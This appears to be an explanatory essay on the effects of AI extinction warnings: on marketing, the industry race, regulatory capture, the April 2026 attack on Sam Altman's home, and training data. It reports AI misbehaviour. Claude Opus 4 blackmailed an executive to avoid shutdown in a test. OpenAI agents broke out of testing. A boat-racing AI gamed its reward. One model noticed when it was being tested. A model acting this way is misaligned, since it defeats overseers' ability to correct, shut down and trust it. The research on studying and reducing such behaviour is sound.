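Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims about a technology but presents them as threats instead of promises. He later discussed the idea on Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Vinsel was writing mostly about academics and journalists, but Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applies the word to the industry's criticism of itself. Jones's charge is more serious, since it accuses executives of promoting their own products rather than of being credulous.

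Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, explains in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) why warnings might help the industry. AI is extremely expensive to build, so companies have to persuade investors and the public that it will transform nearly everything, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio answers that a warning can be true and still help to sell shares, whether or not the speaker intends it. Richard Seymour is less generous in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which treats the warnings as a demand for unprecedented investment.

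A warning might also make a company seem honest. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that speakers can be more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case. The column's examples are OpenAI's GPT-2, which the company held back in 2019 as too dangerous and then released without disaster, and Anthropic's Mythos, which only a few vetted companies could use in April 2026. But Mythos had found previously unknown security flaws in several operating systems, and customers had good reason to want to know about them, whatever publicity Anthropic gained from the announcement.

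The economist Noah Smith thinks such warnings would be terrible salesmanship. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) imagines a salesman offering a microwave oven that cooks perfectly, but leaves its owner unable to work again and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. The range comes from figures that Altman and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have given for that risk from AI.

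A British poll suggests that some customers do react as Smith would. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, almost one in four Britons told the polling firm Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. The share was about a third among people aged 18 to 34. According to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, the great majority of these people had only cut back.

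The poll probably exaggerates the effect. It relied on people to report both what they had done and why, and many Britons had been avoiding AI for other reasons. A King's College London report, summarised in tothemaonline's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), found that 42% were deliberately limiting their use, most often because they worried about privacy and security. Its figures end in June 2026, before Coxon resigned. Someone who had already cut down could easily have cited the warnings when Opinium asked. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons still used AI every week.

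American figures also suggest that worry has little effect on use. Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn’t Trust It* (2026) reports a YouGov survey in which 55% of people with at least one concern about AI used it weekly, compared with 61% of people with none. Privacy was the most common concern, though, and people who fear extinction may behave differently.

There is little sign that warnings win customers, and AI companies don't seem to expect them to. Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the ones he describes advertise help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies.

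Extinction would make every share worthless, so the risk of it gives investors no reason to swap AI shares for supermarket shares. But if a warning also convinces them that AI will soon do most office work, they have a reason to buy AI shares. A call for restrictions should give them a reason to sell, because restrictions would hurt AI companies in particular.

In September 2026, markets reacted much as this reasoning predicts. On Saturday the 12th, Amodei urged the industry to slow down in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Musk and Altman said they agreed. On Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 3% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), and SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, lost 11%. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) was worried that companies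 would rethink their spending on AI.

The sell-off counts against the idea that warnings always please investors. It is less useful for judging whether years of dramatic talk had helped to raise AI share prices, although Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the 2023 investment boom. The sell-off also hurt chipmakers more directly than the companies whose leaders had called for the slowdown. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, citing safety, which would be an odd decision if he were using fear to raise money. Anthropic continued to prepare its own public offering.

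Writing in Prospect, Philip Ball says he thinks the AI industry has spent years cultivating a myth of men so brilliant that nobody else can understand what they make, and that its leaders now seem to believe it. If he is right, their warnings could advertise their products unintentionally, and their sincerity would be weak evidence of danger.

### Warnings and the race

Nature's editors feared an arms race between nations, but companies are racing too, and several of their founders have said they started building AI partly because they feared it.

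In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a May email to Musk, later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI that December. In 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, since Yudkowsky had spent much of his life trying to prevent what Altman was thanking him for.

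Anthropic began in a similar way. Its co-founder Jack Clark joined OpenAI soon after it opened. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) remembers walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei, convinced that they could see where the technology was going, and "a little frightened". They left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front.

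That argument can be valid, but it depends on how much an extra competitor speeds everyone up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one of the existing laboratories builds superintelligence first and 10% if a more careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of winning, its entry lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

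But if the added competition makes every laboratory less careful and raises the overall risk by more than 2.5 percentage points, the newcomer has made things worse. Its founders are badly placed to judge this, because they are estimating their own carefulness and want to build the technology. Each laboratory can also believe it is the careful one, though they can't all be right.

People often describe their motives as nobler than they are, and money, fame and curiosity also drew the founders of AI companies. Google was already working on AI, so a race would probably have started without OpenAI, though perhaps later. Still, if Altman and Clark meant what they wrote, their fear helped create two of the leading competitors. This is the best evidence for Pinker's observation that people who warned about AI have been driving the race.

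Fear can also lead the same people to ask for a slowdown, as Amodei did in 2026. OpenAI paused the training of new models after its agents broke out of testing, but later resumed. Whether a frightened company speeds up or slows down seems to depend largely on what it expects its rivals to do. Amodei's proposals therefore included finding ways to make Chinese developers comply. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

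Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called for strict export controls to secure the American lead in AI. This is compatible with Amodei's plea for a slowdown, since a country with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. But a Chinese official who reads that America intends to keep its lead has a reason to speed up China's AI development.

The American public also wants both caution and a lead over China. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026, while the executives' calls for a slowdown were still in the news. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

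When pollsters ask Americans to choose between caution on AI and competing with China, or to rank the two, they mostly prefer caution, though the two are compatible if China slows down too. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters in which eight in ten favoured careful development and two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In a later poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a science teacher in Utah who could not see why America had to do something just because China was doing it.

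Some groups care more about the race. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, according to irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Yet 44% of them supported a pause in developing the most advanced models, and 40% opposed one. None of these polls compared people who had read a warning with people who hadn't, so they can't show whether warnings make voters more willing to race. But they suggest that a politician who responds to a warning by promising to beat China is not simply doing what frightened voters want.

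### Warnings and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them for their own benefit. A large company can gain even from a rule that costs it money, if the rule burdens smaller competitors more. A $10 million safety test would cost Anthropic less than 0.1% of its revenue from the second quarter of 2026, which was over $11.5 billion, but would cost a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million half of that revenue. A large company that expects this advantage has a reason to exaggerate the danger and ask for the test.

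On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

Sacks was responding to Clark's essay, which began as a talk at a conference in Berkeley. In it, Clark compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark says that people who look closely at modern AI find "a real and mysterious creature". He admits he is deeply afraid, partly because AI systems have begun to help build their successors. He also describes an example that he and Amodei wrote about in 2016, in which an AI steering a boat in a video game learned to drive in circles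 and set the boat on fire because that earned more points than finishing the race.

The essay gives Sacks some support. Clark tells his audience that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that the best course is to tell many more people what the industry is worried about. But he mainly asks for disclosure. He wants the public to force companies like his to share economic data, monitor harm to users' mental health and publish details about whether their systems pursue the goals their makers intended. These duties would do less to keep competitors out than a licence that only a few companies could afford.

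Anthropic's first answers were more about politics than competition. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the attack, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) said the company believed in speaking honestly about AI's risks and benefits, and stressed how much Amodei agreed with Vice President JD Vance. Agreement with Vance does not rule out that the company wanted to hobble its competitors.

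The rules Anthropic supported are a better defence. It had endorsed California's law on the most advanced AI models, which the governor signed about two weeks before Sacks's post. The law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so if anything it gives start-ups a small advantage over Anthropic.

Evidence from one law can't answer every such accusation against Anthropic. In July 2026, 25 companies published a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign it, and critics accused the company of quietly lobbying to restrict such models, which compete with its own. In State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*, Amodei denies ever advocating a ban. After he called for a slowdown that September, Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times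 that Anthropic and OpenAI had become large enough to encourage regulation, control what form it took and so prevent competition.

Whether Luria is right would depend on which developers a slowdown covered. A pause for everyone would preserve the leaders' advantage, because companies could keep selling their existing models, while a pause for only the most advanced developers would let smaller ones catch up. Amodei committed Anthropic to independent safety monitors without waiting for its rivals, which is hard to explain as an attempt to burden them, though OpenAI then said it would do the same.

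Even if Sacks were right about Anthropic's motives, its warnings could still be true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is as dangerous as an executive says. If the danger is real, there is a 90% chance that the executive will warn about it. If it isn't, there is still a 60% chance, because warnings are good for business. By Bayes' rule, the warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 14%:

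(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

If the executive had nothing to gain and would give a false warning only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 50%. The profit motive makes the warning much weaker evidence, but it doesn't give the listener a reason to lower their original estimate of the danger. Reassurances should be discounted for the same reason. Jensen Huang, who calls the doomsday scenarios unfounded, runs the company that sells most of the industry's chips, and venture capitalists like Sacks make money when start-ups escape regulation.

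Anthropic has also been criticized for adding to the danger that Sacks thought it was exaggerating. When Coxon resigned, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Prospect reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Hubinger publicly supported Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic. Coxon's complaint doesn't depend on anyone there being cynical, because people can sincerely fear a technology and still bring it closer by building it.

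## Whether warnings lead to despair, violence or overreaction

Fear of AI led some people to found AI companies. Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan who believed AI would probably end the human race, tried to kill the head of an AI company.

### The attack of April 2026

*Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses Sam Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a three-part document.

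In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges and eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty to the state charges. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that at a bail hearing the prosecutor said Moreno-Gama had planned the attack for weeks, and his lawyer said he had been seeing a psychiatrist since February. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator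 In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that in June police thought he might have had help and were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout.

On 8 July the lawyer for the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home said that his client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that point no court had ruled on his guilt or his motive.

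In December 2025 he wrote on a chat server run by PauseAI, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He also asked on the forum of Stop AI, a smaller protest group, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Reporters for the podcast *The Last Invention* noticed a post like this and asked him to elaborate. According to Longview Investigations, he told them he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering a health insurance executive. They interviewed him in late January, more than two months before the attack.

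### Who blamed whom

Hours after the fire, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). He also complained of an "incendiary" profile of him the New Yorker had published a few days earlier. If the prosecutor is right that the attack took weeks to plan, the profile cannot have prompted the planning.

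Others blamed people who warn of extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the ideas in circulation "do have consequences". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, objected to lumping all of AI's critics together as doomers. According to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, Wolfe viewed Lehane's comments more favorably after reading them in full.

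Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, found the call for calm hollow. In *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, he points out that Altman and his fellow executives had spent a decade describing AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Altman later conceded part of this. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him as saying that AI developers had made the technology seem "really scary" by announcing a 25% chance of destroying the world and racing ahead anyway.

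### How the campaign groups answered

The Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that Moreno-Gama joined the group's public server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and never had a role in its campaigns. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous.

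PauseAI prohibits violence, and its American sister organisation rejects breaking the law as well. Holly Elmore, who leads the American group, says in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) that she expelled two men for wanting to use civil disobedience. They went on to found Stop AI, which also says it is committed to non-violence but has had more trouble keeping to it. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that one of the founders, Sam Kirchner, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted a colleague during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year.

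PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint on them. This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama had found two such movements and neither stopped him. When Stop AI confirmed that talk of violence would get him banned, he stopped posting. A group that warns of extinction can hardly let members discuss killing people, but if it shuts the discussion down, it also loses its chance to talk them out of it. This is one apparent failure, and nobody can count the people who might have done something violent if they hadn't had a protest to attend.

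### Apocalyptic belief and violence

*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) gives the fullest argument that the warnings are partly to blame for such violence. Abrams argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk, which makes them more willing to support or commit extreme acts, since ordinary moral rules no longer seem to apply. Abrams cites the Islamic State, white supremacists who hope to speed up society's collapse, and Ted Kaczynski, whose bombing campaign was meant to bring down industrial society. The case closest to AI is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. Abrams still wants companies to be open about the risks, but with "facts and not fear".

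Abrams also mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, almost none of whom have carried out a bombing. Jehovah's Witnesses have expected Armageddon for well over a century, and they refuse military service. Abrams's examples all come from violent movements, so they can't show how often apocalyptic belief leads to violence. Some are also poor analogies, because the Islamic State and the white supremacists welcome the catastrophe they expect, whereas people who warn about AI want to prevent it.

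The campaigns against nuclear weapons and environmental damage are closer parallels to warnings about AI. New Humanist, a British magazine, notes that the Plowshares group damaged military property in the 1980s, including nuclear warheads, and that some environmental groups have used sabotage for decades. These examples suggest that a movement trying to avert a catastrophe can attract people willing to break the law, although those people mostly attacked property and the great majority of campaigners took no part.

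Research on terrorism suggests that the effect of a message depends heavily on who hears it. In *A False Dichotomy?* (2015), the psychologists Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 terrorists who had acted alone with a matched sample who had belonged to groups. About 32% of the lone actors had a history of mental illness, against about 3% of the group members. The study did not test apocalyptic belief, and it cannot be used to predict who will become violent, since most people with a mental illness never hurt anyone. But it undermines the idea that an attacker must be either ill or ideological. People who are losing touch with reality still take their fears from what they read and hear, which in 2026 could easily include arguments about AI.

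The dates in Moreno-Gama's case fit both explanations. In January, before he started seeing a psychiatrist, he was talking about killing executives, but people are often ill for some time before they get treatment.

Robert Wright's *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026) adds a political cause. He sees no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight as a cause than the perception that rich people are denying those arguments a fair hearing. His example is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $50 million to a political group that opposes AI regulation. Newton similarly expects fewer people to turn to violence if they believe that votes and laws can restrain the companies. This explanation is as hard to verify as Abrams's, but it has a different implication, since quieter warnings would not reduce the lobbying.

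Researchers could test part of Abrams's claim by giving some people a warning about extinction and others an article about something else, then asking both groups whether violence against AI executives is ever justified. After the attack, several users of the social network X said such violence was justified. Approval is far more common than violence, so an experiment could detect a change in approval. It would not show how many of those who approve would ever act.

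### Why one attack gives no rate

Estimating the rate of attacks requires a count of them, the number of people exposed to the warnings and a period of time. Even if everyone agreed on the last two, a count of one would be nearly useless. Suppose that attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, and that one occurred this year. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number per year then runs from about 0.025, or one every forty years, to about 5.6.

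The count also depends on which attacks are included. Three days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". This was violence over AI, but the note did not mention extinction. Including it would double the count without providing evidence of the effect of extinction warnings.

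To find that effect, we would also have to know how many attacks there would have been without the warnings. Someone in acute psychosis might have fixed on another target. Or he might have recovered without hurting anyone, in which case the warnings did help cause his attack.

None of this shows that the effect is small enough to ignore. Even one extra attack a year could cost lives.

### What a speaker answers for

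Wright believes that people are not morally responsible for violence their words provoke if they neither advocate nor intend it. But he thinks it is fair to ask whether certain kinds of speech make violence more likely, so that conscientious people can choose their words better.

His rule is right for someone who gives an accurate warning. A listener who responds by firebombing a house is to blame for the attack. The speaker can still reduce the risk of violence without softening the warning, by saying that killing an executive would be wrong and also wouldn't work, because the company would appoint another one and its rivals would carry on. A listener who takes extinction seriously has more reason to care whether his actions would prevent it.

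Wright's rule is too generous to a speaker who exaggerates. A factory manager who overstates a gas leak to clear the building quickly bears some responsibility for anyone trampled on the stairs, even though he wanted nobody hurt. Exaggerating AI risk is also especially dangerous because people usually think violence in self-defence requires a threat that is both certain and immediate, and exaggeration makes the threat seem more of both. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't exaggerating in this sense, because they believe what they say, but they are responsible for how carefully they reached that belief.

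Someone who calls on people to act is responsible for the action he asks for. "It's time to actually act" could be an appeal to phone a senator or to set a fire, so a responsible speaker would say which. Moreno-Gama's document included a list of addresses, which made it clear that he meant violence. Yudkowsky and Soares do propose force, but by governments enforcing a halt, and that no more invites private violence than support for the police does. A frightened reader may miss that distinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares can easily state it explicitly.

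### Distress and fatalism

Very few people who despair about AI will become violent, but many more might sleep badly, give up on their plans or decide that nothing can be done. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose". Some of the people giving the warnings also show signs of despair. Abrams quotes the trailer for the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*, in which a speaker claims to know people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school.

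Polls are a poor guide to how common such feelings are. New Humanist reports that 39% of Americans told YouGov in 2024 that they were concerned about AI possibly ending the human race, but someone can give that answer and never think about it again. The experiments on AI messages are limited too, because they mostly recorded what people believed or felt soon after reading. Neither the polls nor the experiments support an estimate of how many people, young or old, the warnings have seriously distressed.

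Surveys about climate change show what better evidence might look like. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and published the results in *The Lancet Planetary Health* in 2021. Of the respondents, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. If AI came to affect young people in the same way, the harm would be far larger than that of a handful of attacks.

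However, that survey could not separate the effect of warnings from that of floods and heatwaves. Distress was also greater among people who thought their governments were responding badly. This fits Wright and Newton's suspicion that people are angry or hopeless about AI partly because nobody in power seems to be listening.

People who are distressed about AI risk may still campaign to reduce it, but fatalists see no reason to. To find out whether warnings cause distress or fatalism, researchers would have to follow people for months after they encountered the warnings and ask about their sleep, their plans and whether they think anyone can reduce the risk. They would also have to compare them with similar people who hadn't encountered the warnings.

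### Fear and the law

Frightened governments can do more damage than frightened individuals. An article in New Humanist argues that fear tempts democracies to adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that the damage remains after the fear fades. It calls for AI laws that are limited in scope, reversible, and open to public debate and legal challenge. It criticizes Britain and the United States for setting up their AI safety institutes without an act of Parliament or Congress, although the institutes could only make recommendations. It also criticizes the European Union's AI Act, which went through the proper democratic steps, for lacking a clause that would make it expire unless legislators renewed it.

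Violence can also tempt governments to overreact. Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor in San Francisco, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). That is reasonable for a firebombing, but a government that came to see everyone who warns of extinction as a potential terrorist could use the same powers against peaceful campaigners. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, cautions against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force.

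One reply to the worry about overreaction is that waiting is also dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change but may not have as long to deal with catastrophic risks from AI. Unlike a bad law, which a parliament can repeal, extinction is irreversible. If Bengio is right about the time available, a careful process that takes ten years could be more reckless than acting sooner.

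This justifies speed, but not every power that a frightened government might ask for. Emergency powers are also hard to repeal, since officials get used to them and seldom give them up voluntarily. An expiry date solves part of the problem, because the legislature can act quickly but has to reconsider once people are calmer. It suits a rule on safety testing better than the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would protect nobody if it lapsed before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely.

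## Whether stories of dangerous AI influence AI models

Companies train AI models on published text, including warnings about AI. In May 2026 Anthropic blamed some bad behaviour by its model Claude on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Elon Musk asked on X whether that made it Yudkowsky's fault, then added "Maybe me too", as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Maybe me too’*. Musk may have been joking, but the accusation is serious because, if it is right, people who warn that AI will deceive and attack us are helping to produce AI that behaves this way.

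### From a story to a model's behaviour

A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing. In later training, the developer demonstrates or rewards the behaviour it wants, such as answering questions helpfully and refusing to help build a bomb.

A pretrained model continues a text in whatever way its training makes likely. If the text begins by telling an AI that engineers will shut it down tonight, the model is likely to write that the AI fights back, because much of the writing about that situation is science fiction in which it does. This would do little harm if the model could only write stories, but companies now connect models to email accounts and other software, where a model that continues the story can send a real threat.

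Text may influence a model's behavior even without a plot. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. A plain prediction that advanced AI will deceive its makers could in principle influence a model in the same way.

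In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applied this idea to writing about AI risk. Turner argued that a model trained to predict blog posts about powerful AI having bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals. This loop is called self-fulfilling misalignment, because researchers call an AI misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions.

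Turner told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical". He had noticed that models misbehave in ways that closely match what safety researchers had predicted online. Perhaps the models learned this behavior from the predictions, but perhaps the researchers were right, or were looking only for what they expected to find. Observing finished models can't show which explanation is correct, so testing them requires an experiment that varies the training text.

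### Training models on different accounts of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), small by current standards. One model got ordinary web text. Another got the same text with about 9% replaced to remove hostile machines such as HAL 9000 and most discussion of AI. The other two got the ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

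The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with goals of its own. In one question, based on the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' values or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues left the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

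| Training text | Misaligned choices in situations the added documents covered | Misaligned choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

With two options per question, random guessing would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text therefore leaned slightly towards good behaviour, and the documents about misbehaving AI removed that lean without creating a clear preference for misbehaviour. They also had no effect on the situations they didn't cover. These results came after pretraining on about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of such documents, written to match the questions. That is roughly as much text as 37,000 books of 100,000 words each, so one more book or speech about extinction would add very little by comparison.

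The filtered model is better evidence for Turner's worry, because removing existing text cut misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points. But the filter removed news, research and fiction about AI, including text with nothing alarming in it, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing warnings.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given good examples. The benefit of the good examples therefore lasted. The model given bad examples also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, so the harm from those examples had not lasted. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later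 training to correct.

When researchers added examples of AI behaving badly only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm persisted. Such text seems to matter more when it is concentrated late in pretraining than when it is scattered throughout the data. Examples of AI behaving well also worked when added late, so developers could use them on an existing model, though they lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

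These models were too weak to carry out long tasks with software, so the experiment measured which of two actions they picked, not what they would actually do. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run of each kind, and their later training was much simpler than what leading companies use.

### Anthropic's stories about good AI

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with far more capable models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They were trying to explain the result of a test from the year before, in which Anthropic put Claude in charge of email at a fictional company. Claude found messages revealing that it would soon be shut down and that an executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*.

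Kutasov and colleagues decided that later training had mostly failed to cover the situation, rather than accidentally rewarding such behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, in which the model had no email account or other tools. They think the model fell back on pretraining in the unfamiliar setting and treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had mostly affected how the model behaves as the Claude character.

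The Euronews headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) leaves out half of the explanation, which is that Anthropic's own safety training had a gap. The half about stories is less certain. Kutasov and colleagues say Claude "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a version without science fiction.

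Researchers had an AI system write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. They trained a model on these stories, gave it some ordinary chat training, and compared it with a model that had only the chat training. The stories reduced misbehaviour, although they were not about blackmail. A larger collection, which also included documents explaining the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories of AIs handling difficult situations calmly reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

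That is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but weaker evidence that bad stories caused the original problem, because good stories could help even if something else caused it.

Stories were also a less efficient remedy than some other training data. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar tests cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about 1%.

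Versions of a smaller model trained on documents about the constitution also kept their lead through a further round of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for what it does. But that round was meant to make the model harmless, so the result doesn't show that the effect would survive long training on coding or hacking tasks.

According to Anthropic's shorter account, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's own score is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Transformer reports that in some evaluations Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested over 80% of the time, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently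 outside it. This doubt applies less to the experiments with stories, because the stories didn't resemble the test.

### How far such training spreads

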